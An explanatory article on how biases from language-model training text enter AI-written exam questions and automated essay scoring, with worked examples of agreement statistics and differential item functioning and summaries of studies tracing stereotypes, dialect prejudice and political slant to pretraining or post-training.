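# Bias from training text in AI-written exam material and automated scoring

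## How training text can affect exam questions and scores

Language models are computer systems that learn to predict text from very large collections of human writing. They can now write exam questions, draft answer keys and score student essays. The writing they learn from contains stereotypes, political slants and habits of judgement, and some of these can end up in the questions and scores they produce.

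Cost gives testing organisations an obvious reason to use the models anyway. In *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, a guide for US state education agencies, Lorié and Dadey (2026) cite an average of $3,700 to create and review one question for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US national school test. Human scoring and field testing (trying out new questions on students) are also among the most expensive parts of the work.

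### What a model takes from its training text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numerical settings, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Over an enormous quantity of text, the model learns how likely each token is, given the text before it. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes these likelihoods as conditional probabilities.

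This procedure does not distinguish facts from prejudices. If most sentences about nurses in the collection continue with "she", then "she" is the better prediction, and training makes the model more likely to choose it. Bulut and colleagues say that a model whose training text mostly ties a group to certain characteristics may write test questions that do the same.

After pretraining, developers train the model further on sample instructions and answers, people's ratings of its output, and written rules of conduct. This stage, called post-training, makes a text predictor respond usefully to requests, such as one for five questions on a passage. Post-training adjusts the parameters that pretraining produced and brings in the opinions of the raters and rule writers. A slant in the finished model could therefore come from either stage. To find out which, researchers have to vary one stage and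 hold the other fixed.

A testing company may also train the model on its existing questions, or connect it to a set of documents to draw on while writing. Lorié and Dadey warn that unrepresentative documents or instructions can introduce further bias at this stage.

### One question, from source text to score

A hypothetical history question for fifteen-year-olds includes a short source text about a strike at a textile mill. In part one, students choose the main cause of the strike from four options. In part two, they write a short essay on whether the workers were right to stop work. Test developers use the term "item" for the source text, question, options and answer key together.

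A model that writes the source text for an exam question might call strikers "a mob" and the owners "local employers". Every fact in the passage may be correct, but the student has no other account to compare it with. If most of the old newspaper reports in the training data took the owners' side, this is the wording the model learned.

A model can also write the question and its answer options. A wrong option that blames the hot tempers of immigrant workers exposes every student to a stereotype, including those who reject that option. The wording may also require knowledge unrelated to history, such as how a power loom works.

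Training text can also bias the answer key. If the key lists "outside agitators" as the main cause of a strike, every student who picks "a cut in wages" loses the mark, even though historians might have good reasons to disagree about the cause.

Part two needs a rubric, the written criteria for scoring the essay. A model might draft a criterion such as "acknowledges the harm to local business". Unless the rubric also rewards attention to the workers' hardship, this criterion gives credit only for the consideration that one side emphasises, even though it looks like a demand for balance.

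The student's answer should be the only step that doesn't involve a model. But a scorer may still react to features of the student's writing and views, such as dialect, second-language grammar or a political opinion. Models can also write imitation student answers, called synthetic essays, which developers may use to train scoring systems. Finally, a computer system scores the answer. This system may be a model judge, a general language model that receives the essay and the rubric and returns a number.

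Checking only the scoring will miss many faults from earlier steps. A scorer can apply a biased rubric with perfect accuracy, and its scores will then match those of any human who applies the same rubric. Fairness review is meant to catch the earlier faults by having people check the content for material that offends or unfairly favours some test takers.

### Social bias and cognitive bias

A teacher marking the strike essays thinks strikes are irresponsible and gives students who side with the owners slightly more credit for equally good arguments. This is social bias, a systematic difference in how groups or political positions are treated, for no reason relevant to the task.

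Now suppose the teacher has no view on strikes but loves a good opening sentence. One essay begins beautifully, so the teacher also gives it high marks for organisation and evidence, though it cites no evidence. This is cognitive bias, a systematic error of judgement, and it may affect every group of students equally.

Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* observes that a human rater may overlook missing requirements when an answer has impressive extras or matches the rater's own beliefs. It counts avoiding this error as a possible advantage of machine scoring. That is fair for a program that only checks for required elements, but much less obvious for a language model, which has learned from the writing of people with these weaknesses.

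The two kinds of bias need different tests. To test for social bias, a researcher can change the group or the opinion in an essay, keep the quality constant, and see whether the score changes. This test would not detect the bias of the teacher who loves openings. To detect that, the researcher has to change the opening and see whether the score changes.

### When a lower average is a biased score

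Suppose that students at one school average 3.9 on the essay and students at another average 3.1. These averages alone cannot show whether the scoring is biased, because the students at the second school may have had worse teaching and written weaker essays. *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019), a statement from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), compares faulting a test for such inequities to blaming a thermometer for global warming. It also quotes the profession's testing standards, under which group differences should prompt "heightened scrutiny" but do not by themselves show bias.

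The thermometer comparison assumes that the thermometer works, which has not yet been established for a new scoring system. Judging whether a score is biased requires another estimate of what the essay deserves, usually from trained human raters. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the US testing organisation ETS, describes how to produce these ratings. Developers write a rubric, annotate sample answers, train raters on them, test whether the raters can apply the rubric, and keep monitoring them as they score. If these raters also give the second school an average of 3.1, the machine has added no gap of its own, but if they give it 3.9, the machine may be biased.

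Human scores are an imperfect reference, partly because raters make random errors. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, lists fatigue, misunderstandings and carelessness among the causes, and uses the standard model in which an observed score equals a true score plus a random error. These errors partly cancel out when scores are averaged, so the average of two raters' scores is more reliable than either score alone.

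Averaging scores does not remove a bias that raters share. In Uto's model, the "true" score is the average that the whole population of raters would give, so if nearly all of them mark down a certain dialect, the true score is too low. Comparing raters will not reveal the problem. McCaffrey and colleagues point out that an error common to all raters produces no disagreement between them.

Automated scoring can match human raters equally well for every group and still be unfair. *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025) distinguishes this consistency from fairness in the full sense used by testing specialists, which requires scores to have the same meaning and support the same uses for different groups.

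### Zero-shot scoring and trained scorers

There are two main ways to get a score from a model, and bias enters each one differently. In zero-shot scoring, the model receives the essay, the rubric and an instruction to score, but no scored examples. Its standard for a "well-organised" essay comes from pretraining and post-training. It hasn't been calibrated to human scores for this writing task, so its scores may be consistently higher or lower than those of human raters.

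A trained scorer, usually a smaller model, learns from a large set of essays that humans have already scored. Training brings its predictions as close as possible to the human scores, typically by minimising the average squared difference. This should make its scores about as high overall as the raters'. The scorer also learns other patterns in the human scores, and McCaffrey and colleagues state that algorithms trained to predict human ratings will reflect the raters' biases.

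In both cases developers still need human scores for checking the results, and this is where the statistics come in.

### Agreement and severity in numbers

Here are eight invented essays, four from each of two groups of students, with the scores in matching order.

| | Human scores | Machine scores |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Group B | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The machine ranks the essays within each group correctly, but it scores everyone in group B one point too low.

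The most common measure of agreement in this field is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 at the level of chance. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation for a program that evaluates scoring systems, gives it in a form that is easy to work by hand, where M stands for machine scores and H for human scores:

QWK = 2 × Cov(M, H) ÷ [Var(M) + Var(H) + (mean of M − mean of H)²]

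The covariance, Cov, measures how much the two sets of scores rise and fall together, and the variance, Var, measures how spread out each set is. For all eight essays, the covariance is 1.25, the variances are 1.5 for the machine and 1.25 for the humans, and the means are 3.0 and 3.5. So QWK = 2.5 ÷ (1.5 + 1.25 + 0.25) = 0.83.

The standardised mean difference (SMD) measures whether the machine is too harsh or too generous on average:

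SMD = (mean of M − mean of H) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two variances, here 1.17. (Some evaluators, including RSMTool, divide by the human standard deviation instead.) The SMD for all eight essays is −0.5 ÷ 1.17 = −0.43. For group A alone it is 0, and for group B it is −1 ÷ 1.12 = −0.89.

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, report that evaluators commonly accept a QWK of at least 0.70 and an SMD below 0.15. The QWK of 0.83 meets this standard, and so does group B's own QWK of 0.71, even though every score in the group is wrong. Only the SMD falls outside the accepted range.

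A larger group A can easily mask the penalty in the overall figures. Suppose there are 36 essays from group A and still only four from group B, with the same spread of human scores and the same one-point penalty. The overall QWK rises to 0.96 and the overall SMD shrinks to −0.09. Both figures now pass, even though each student in group B still loses a full point.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) sets two sensible criteria for a well-aligned scorer: a QWK near 1 and an average error near 0. In the 40-essay example, the average error across all 40 essays is only a tenth of a point, so the criteria help group B only if someone applies them to that group separately.

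Random error in the human scores can also keep QWK below 1. If the true scores have a variance of 1 and each human rater adds random error with a variance of 0.5, averaging two raters cuts the error variance to 0.25. True differences between essays then make up 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%, of the variance in the averaged scores. Uto shows that even a flawless scorer could then reach a QWK of only about √0.80, or 0.89, against those averages. The two raters would agree with each other at about 0.67, so a machine with a QWK of 0.75 would exceed the agreement between humans but still have plenty of room to improve.

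### Differential item functioning

QWK and SMD compare two sets of scores for the same answers. To check whether a question itself works differently for two groups, testing specialists look for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when people of equal overall ability have different chances of answering correctly depending on their group.

In a hypothetical mathematics test, 100 students from each of two groups answer a fractions item. The developers split the students into a lower and an upper half by total score. Group A has 20 students in the lower half and 80 in the upper half, and group B has the reverse. In both groups, 50% of the lower half and 80% of the upper half answer the item correctly. Overall, 74 students in group A get it right, compared with 56 in group B. The item shows no differential item functioning (DIF), because this 18-percentage-point gap only reflects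 the groups' difference in total scores.

Now a model rewrites the item as a story about cricket scores, and few students in group B know the game.

| Total test score | Group A correct | Group B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 10 of 20 (50%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Upper half | 64 of 80 (80%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

Students in groups A and B with similar total scores now have different chances of answering the item correctly, which is called differential item functioning (DIF). The Mantel-Haenszel procedure, a common way to detect DIF, combines the rows into a single odds ratio. Here the odds of a correct answer are about 2.5 times as high for a student in group A as for a comparable student in group B. The ratio for the original item was 1.

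Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for item bias. Someone still has to judge whether the extra difficulty belongs to the skill being tested, and knowledge of cricket has nothing to do with fractions. DIF analysis can also miss bias that runs through a whole test. It matches students by their total scores, so if every item were about cricket, group B's totals would fall too and the analysis would miss much of the problem. With essays, a gap between matched students might come from the scorer instead of the question. Human scorers could always cause such a gap, but Bulut and colleagues note that AI scoring adds a possible source of unfairness that did not exist when specialists developed DIF methods.

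## Experiments that trace bias back to pretraining

Testing companies usually start from a model that someone else has pretrained and can adjust only what comes after pretraining, so it matters to them whether a bias entered the model in pretraining or in post-training.

Three experiments published between 2023 and 2025 support the view that models inherit bias from pretraining. None involved scoring student work. One had models detect hate speech and misinformation, one gave them decision problems, and one had them judge people from their tweets. The models tested are now old, so it also matters whether newer studies find the same thing.

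### Why a correlation is not enough

The simplest way to look for the source of a model's slant is to compare its training text with its answers. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did this for three families of open models. They classified samples of the training documents by stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, and asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements on the same issues. The average correlation between the documents' stances and the models' was 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

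This is weaker evidence for pretraining than it appears. In Olmo 3, the only one of these models with all its training stages open to study, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining collection and by 6.3 to 1 in the instruction data used in post-training. If the model gives left-leaning answers, either collection could be responsible. The pretraining collections of the three families also had very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's answers would probably match another family's collection almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their result is not causal.

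An experiment avoids this problem by changing the suspected cause directly. Suppose a researcher takes two identical copies of a pretrained model and trains one further on newspapers that sided with mill owners, and the other on newspapers that sided with strikers. Both copies then get the same post-training and the same request to score the same essay. If their scores differ, neither post-training nor the wording of the request can explain the difference, because both were identical for the two copies. The remaining explanations are the newspapers and chance. The researcher can check for chance by repeating the training with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. If the difference keeps appearing, the newspapers caused it.

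To test post-training instead, the researcher starts from one pretrained model and varies only the later training. Either kind of experiment shows only the effect of the change the researcher made. The newspaper experiment would show that newspaper text can shift scores, but a model on the market might have got its slant from something else.

### Further training on partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models from 2019, on six text collections of similar size. Each collection contained left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit. The researchers filtered out potentially hateful posts because they wanted to study the effect of ordinary partisan writing.

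"From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks" (Feng et al., 2023) measured each model's politics with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. RoBERTa fills in blanks, so it was given "I ___ with this statement", and the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose" were compared. Further training on left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most of the other shifts were small, and training on more text or for longer did not push the model to extreme scores.

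The second half of the experiment is more like exam scoring. Feng and colleagues trained the original RoBERTa and four of its partisan versions on the same human-labelled examples of hate speech. Developers make a trained scorer in much the same way, with essay scores in place of the labels. On one of the two hate speech datasets, the five detectors had nearly the same overall accuracy, between 88.3% and 88.8%. The scores for hate speech against particular groups varied more:

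| Further training text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | White people | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

Both left-leaning versions were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, while the right-leaning versions were slightly better at detecting it against white people. For hate speech against men, the version trained on right-leaning news scored best and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit scored worst, so the results fit no simple political pattern. In the misinformation task, left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and right-leaning versions did the opposite.

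Training on identical labelled examples did not erase the effect of the earlier text. A testing company therefore cannot assume that training on good human scores will remove a bias from the underlying model, and an overall accuracy figure may not reveal it. But most of the gaps are one or two points, and the breakdown by group has no margins of error, so some gaps may be noise. Left-leaning and right-leaning forums also discuss different subjects, so a model may recognise more insults against a group simply because it was trained on more text about that group. A final round of training on purely partisan text is also not much like ordinary pretraining, which mixes all kinds of writing.

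### Exchanging the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied cognitive bias by varying both the pretrained model and the finetuning data. They finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data (sample requests with suitable answers) and, separately, on the other model's. They used three random seeds for each of the four combinations, which gave 12 newly trained models.

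The researchers tested 32 cognitive biases with pairs of questions. To test for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, one question asks what share of a budget to allocate. The other asks the same thing, but only after asking whether the share should be more than 74%. A model whose answer rises after the mention of 74% gets a positive score, on a scale from −1 to 1. The 32 scores together form a profile of the model.

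Models that share the main source of these biases should have similar bias profiles. To test whether that source is pretraining or instruction data, Itzhak and colleagues grouped models both ways and compared the groupings with a silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap completely and near 1 when they are clearly separate. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, compared with 0.028 for instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. The pattern was the same in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

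Grouping by pretraining scored higher in this comparison, but 0.104 is still a weak grouping. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and internal design, so "pretraining" here covers everything about the starting model, including but not limited to its training text. To save computing costs, the researchers used a less demanding training method and a small sample of one instruction dataset. Their main experiment did not include training on raters' preferences.

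Belief bias is the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On logically valid arguments, both pretrained models had belief bias scores near zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their original instruction training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the models' instruction data, most OLMo versions stayed negative and most T5 versions stayed positive. A pretrained model can therefore look unbiased on a test and still determine the direction of the bias that appears after instruction training.

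### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, changed the text that a model reads but not its training. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They placed each version in a sentence such as "A person who says '...' tends to be" and compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word. They never mentioned race. They repeated the tests with unrelated tweets in the two dialects.

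Across 12 versions of five models, up to GPT-4, the models assigned worse adjectives and less prestigious jobs to writers of African American English than to writers of standard English. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of writers of African American English and 62.1% of writers of standard English. For murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for the first group and 22.8% for the second. All the models also rated writers of African American English as less intelligent, which is probably the result closest to a teacher's judgement.

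The translated pairs have the same meaning and differ only in dialect, so the dialect must cause the difference. (The percentages also include the unrelated tweets, where the topic could play a part, but the two sets gave similar results.) This doesn't show where the prejudice came from, but GPT-2 and RoBERTa also had it without any training on human feedback, so such feedback is not necessary to produce it. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the source is web text, including parodies of the dialect, but they did not test this by changing the training text.

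When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3 produced adjectives with an average favourability of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2. GPT-3.5, its successor trained on human feedback, averaged 1.05. When the models had only the dialect to go on, the averages were −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, a difference that could easily be chance. Post-training seems to have improved what the model says about the group but left its reaction to the dialect almost unchanged. This is weaker evidence than the translated tweets, because the comparison is small and the two commercial models may differ in other ways. It does suggest that a scoring model's answers to questions about a group are a poor guide to how it will treat that group's writing.

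The dialect prejudice persists in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-series model, all from 2024, on the same translated tweets. The models rated the African American English versions worse on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap grew when a model rated both versions side by side, which is a concern for any scoring system that ranks answers against each other.

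The evidence that post-training hides the prejudice is less consistent. In the study by Kondapally and colleagues, naming the dialect made the gap larger. *Aligning to What?* (2025), a study of the limits of human feedback training, found unfavourable associations in all its models when it asked openly about African Americans. How much prejudice post-training hides apparently depends on the model and on how the question is worded.

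### Following newer models through training

Some developers now publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at many points during training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 of them, from models with up to 13 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy", and recorded how often a model assigned a higher probability to the stereotype. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, this preference rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still learning basic language. Overall, it changed little after that, even in post-training.

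They also added noise to the models' internal values for the group word ("Italy"), which weakened the preference for the stereotype. Copying clean values from the pretrained version into the post-trained version restored the preference about as well as using the post-trained version's own clean values. So the post-trained model still relied on associations from pretraining.

A further test compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of pretraining text with otherwise identical settings. This design is closer to ordinary pretraining than adding partisan text at the end. All the mixtures produced broadly similar bias profiles, and changing the mixture had unpredictable effects. Removing Reddit from one collection brought gender scores closer to neutral, but race scores rose on one test and fell on the other. In a separate set of models that differed only in their random seed, the score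 for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points. Yahia and colleagues argue convincingly that stereotypes enter during pretraining, but dropping one source of text probably won't remove them.

### The case for post-training

The best evidence that bias comes from post-training instead concerns bias between countries. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared models from seven companies before and after post-training. They described invented incidents between real countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven pretrained models were close to neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had no significant preference about China after pretraining, but after post-training it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction expected from the developer's home country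 or region, though with only seven companies this could be a coincidence.

Post-training clearly made a difference here, but it may not have created the preference. A pretrained model can look neutral and still shape the later bias, as the belief bias results showed, and Bladon and Bent accept that their test may miss hidden preferences in pretrained models. They also cannot say which part of post-training was responsible. Companies add instruction data, raters' preferences and their own rules between the two versions, and they do not publish enough to separate the effects. A national preference could be deliberate, or it could be a side effect of training the model to be helpful or to avoid harmful answers.

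Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) isolated the raters' influence in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which the better one is labelled, and then scores new answers. Developers use these scores to train chatbots. The researchers built reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same preference data and settings. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about freedom and achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about love and friendship.

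The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed as the amount of preference data grew, but closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Versions built from a third model, Qwen, still differed from the others after that much data. Llama and Gemma had already been instruction-trained before the experiment, but their purely pretrained versions showed the same difference. The most relevant result for exam scoring may be that two scorers trained on identical human judgements still scored differently because they started from different models.

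None of these experiments varied only the developers' written rules, so how much those rules contribute to bias is unknown. Apart from the rules, the source seems to depend on the type of bias. Stereotypes and dialect prejudice are present before post-training and largely survive it, while favoring one country over another becomes visible mainly after it.

### The wording of the prompt

Some apparent biases may come from the way a researcher phrases the request. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 4,442 trivial choices, such as naming a random butterfly. They asked each question 30 times in the same words and then placed it in 30 everyday situations. When the wording stayed the same, one version of Olmo 3 always chose the monarch butterfly, and it still did so in 93% of the situations. It chose 42 as a random number 73% of the time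 when the wording stayed the same, but in only 13% of the situations.

The researchers repeated the test after each stage of Olmo 3's training. Strong preferences that survived rewording appeared in 9.8% of questions after pretraining and 12.6% at the end of post-training. Preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Post-training therefore mostly added preferences that depended on the wording, at least for choices as harmless as these.

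Vo and colleagues conclude that the stable preferences are harder to remove. Their figures support this for changes to the instructions, which removed about 15% of the stable preferences and 23% of the others, but retraining the model on varied answers removed about 40% of both kinds.

A developer who finds that a model judge gives lower scores to essays that support strikes could start by rescoring the essays with several wordings of the prompt. If the penalty appears with only some wordings, better instructions may be enough. If it appears with all of them, the developer probably has to retrain the model or choose another one.

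## Stereotypes and unequal background knowledge in AI-written test items

A model that favors stereotyped sentences in an experiment can still write exam questions without an obvious stereotype. Testing experts who read AI-written items object more often to questions that give an advantage to test takers with certain background knowledge than to stereotypes. For example, a question may be easy only for people who follow American pop music.

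The most detailed study of such faults is ETS's *Identifying Fairness Issues in Automatically Generated Testing Content* (Stowe, Longwill and colleagues, 2024). It examined texts that GPT-4 had written for a large English proficiency test.

### A question about a concert tour

In one example, a speaker asks whether a friend went to one of "The Eras Tour" shows, and the friend answers "Yes–I love Taylor Swift!" The test taker has to decide whether the answer fits the question. A fluent English speaker who has never heard of the tour may get this wrong, while a weaker speaker who is a fan sees the connection. The item therefore measures knowledge of Taylor Swift as well as English. In the corrected version, the first speaker asks about "the music concert" and the friend praises the performance.

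The original item's reference to Taylor Swift's tour probably comes from the training text, even though the item is inoffensive and contains no stereotype. The web has so much writing about Swift that a model is likely to mention her tour in a dialogue about concerts. The model has no information about what the test takers know unless the prompt describes them.

ETS classes this item under knowledge, skill and ability, a category that covers anything some test takers lack and the test isn't meant to measure. It also includes references to Fahrenheit temperatures and Fourth of July barbecues. The other category is emotion. In one example, a speaker mentions that Luis is in hospital and another replies that he had a bad case of Covid-19. A test taker who has lost a parent to the disease may stop concentrating, and their score would then partly reflect how well they stayed composed.

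The emotion category is very broad. Stowe and colleagues used the texts that experts had flagged to draw up a list of topics to avoid, including romance, golf, housing shortages and artificial intelligence. Some of the list looks overcautious, and a history exam could hardly follow it, since an item about a mill strike has to mention hardship. The researchers acknowledge that their definition of fairness is specific to this test.

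ETS's content experts checked 601 texts for fairness problems and labelled each problem by category. They judged only the source text, not the question, answer options or key. They found problems in 118 texts, or 19.6%. Of these, 57 had a knowledge problem and 74 an emotional one, so 13 had both. The rate varied with the kind of text, from 13% of short talks to 31% of passages for a text-completion task.

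ETS cannot publish texts that it might use in a real test, so the study contains only texts that reviewers had already rejected, most of them for other reasons. The share of unfair texts in everything GPT-4 wrote may therefore be lower than a fifth. If reviewers had rejected half of the total, for example, the flagged texts would be about 10% of it. The labels are also expert predictions. No test takers answered these items, so the study cannot show how many marks test takers would lose on the concert question.

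### Finding the faults automatically

Stowe and colleagues wanted a filter to remove the worst texts before human review. They tried small models trained on the labelled texts, a program that grouped texts by topic, and GPT-4 with various instructions. They then tested each method on 48 new texts, half of which had a fairness problem.

In the results below, precision is the share of flagged texts that had a problem, and recall is the share of problem texts that the method flagged. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

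| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a short general instruction | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with a short version of the fairness guidelines | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Grouping by topic | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| DeBERTa, a small trained model | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 with the list of topics to avoid | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| The same list plus labelled examples | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
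| The same list plus examples and self-correction | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The general instruction was that a text should be fair, free of bias and negative emotion, and independent of special skills or culture. This is roughly what a busy teacher might type. With this instruction, GPT-4 found one of the 24 faulty texts.

The best method gave GPT-4 a few labelled texts with explanations in addition to the topic list. It also had GPT-4 judge texts that experts had already labelled and rewrite its own instructions to cover each case it got wrong. This method found 17 of the 24 faulty texts and wrongly flagged three good ones.

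The researchers also tested the methods on conversations and replies to written requests, two kinds of text they had not used during development. The method that had done best on the earlier texts found only 2 of the 15 faulty texts here, while the plain topic list found 7. No method had an F1 above 0.50. Fifteen texts are too few for a precise comparison, but a filter that works on one part of a test clearly needs checking again before anyone uses it on another.

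Knowledge problems were much harder to find than emotional ones. Across both sets of new texts, DeBERTa found 75% of the emotional problems and 8% of the knowledge problems. (The article's prose reverses these categories, but its table and the results of similar models support this reading.) No method found more than 47% of the knowledge problems. Emotional problems often have a recognisable vocabulary, such as words for illness and accidents, while knowledge problems can involve a concert tour, a temperature scale or a legal term, which have no vocabulary in common. To catch knowledge problems, a detector has to estimate what a test taker in another country is unlikely to know.

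GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably do better with the same instructions. This kind of fault was still hard to detect in more recent work, although that work did not use a strong model. Maeda and Lu (2026), in *Automated item evaluation*, used 52,759 mathematics and English items from US state tests to build and test a system that predicts which items a testing programme will permanently reject. The system caught 64% of all rejected items, but only 27% of those rejected over bias, sensitivity, fairness or accessibility.

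Current technology might do better than 27%. The system combined a small trained classifier with written critiques from a model of only 600 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. It worked without the reading passages, although 91% of the items in the fairness group were English items, where the fault may well have been in the passage. The figure also comes from a small sample, because only about a fifth of the rejected items had a usable explanation. A filter that uses this little compute will probably let most fairness problems through.

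### Stereotypes in "culturally responsive" biology questions

Stowe and colleagues saw few of the familiar stereotypes in their texts, but they had not asked GPT-4 to write about culture. In *STEM item generation*, Lambert and Jones asked ChatGPT-4o for 100 multiple-choice questions for an introductory university biology exam, and then for 100 more that were "culturally responsive", meaning they should connect with the backgrounds of different students.

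They made both requests from three accounts, because a person's earlier queries can affect ChatGPT's later answers. The first was Lambert's own account, which she had used for coding questions, meal planning and editing, including drafts that probably reflected her support for equity in assessment. They created a second account and used it to engage with far-right news and opinion. The third had no history.

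With both Lambert's account and the new one, ChatGPT usually responded to the request for culture by adding an opening sentence to an ordinary question. In one question, a Palestinian engineer designs green roofs, and the student has to name the plant structure that reduces water loss, so the engineer is irrelevant to the answer. Other openings relied on stereotypes. A question about cells opened with a Chinese herbalist studying ginseng, and one about genetics opened with "A Pakistani village experiences frequent cousin marriages."

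The request also changed which biology topics the exam covered. According to Lambert, questions about ecology, farming, plants and food rose from 26% of the exam to 70%, and questions about alleles (variants of a gene) disappeared. ChatGPT apparently associated cultural diversity with farming and food. A student who had revised genetics would have done worse on the second exam, whatever their background, and a reviewer reading one question at a time would not notice the shift in topics.

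A quarter of the culturally responsive questions from the account with the far-right history mentioned "Christian", "God", "missionary" or "church", and another 8% mentioned a patriot or soldier. Everyone the questions showed at work or in education was male. Even the account's ordinary biology exam had no questions on evolution, while the exam from Lambert's account had eight and the one from the new account had three.

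Lambert and Jones report that the differences in topic between the accounts were far larger than chance would produce. But their statistical test treats the 100 questions in a set as independent, when each question in a conversation can influence the next. They also had only one account of each type, and even the two less political accounts differed considerably. Questions about cells made up 29% of the ordinary exam from Lambert's account and 55% of the one from the new account. The missing questions on evolution could therefore be an accident of a single run, though the religious and patriotic content is much harder to explain that way.

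If the account history did cause it, that history is a source of bias separate from pretraining and post-training. Two teachers could send the same request to the same model and get exams with different slants, without either knowing. Lambert and Jones sensibly recommend drafting items from a new or dedicated account. That removes the influence of earlier conversations, but the new account's questions had the same superficial cultural openings as Lambert's.

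In all three ordinary exam sets, the correct answer was option C between 57% and 59% of the time. A student who knew no biology but always chose C would have outscored many who had studied. This favours students coached in test-taking tricks, and a developer can fix it by shuffling the options.

### Giving generated items to pupils

To find out whether generated items favour a group, researchers need people to answer them. In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues tested such items for the IEA, which runs the international mathematics and science test TIMSS. They had GPT-4o write items in Polish for fourth-graders, with very little human editing. In autumn 2024, about 1,200 pupils in southern Poland took tests that mixed 96 of these items with 96 from TIMSS. Each pupil answered only some of the items, and the researchers planned for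 about 250 pupils per item.

They checked for differential item functioning (DIF) with logistic regression, which predicts the odds that a pupil will answer an item correctly:

log odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × ability + b₂ × gender + b₃ × (ability × gender)

Without DIF, b₂ and b₃ are both zero, because gender adds nothing once the equation includes ability. If only b₂ differs from zero, one gender has the same advantage in log odds at every level of ability. If b₃ differs from zero, the size of the advantage depends on ability.

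Four items showed differential item functioning (DIF), all in science. Two were generated and two came from TIMSS. Three of the four favoured boys and concerned electrical conductivity, and the other favoured girls and concerned staying healthy. Muszyński and colleagues conclude that generated and real items did not differ in DIF, although the generated ones had more problems overall, especially with difficulty.

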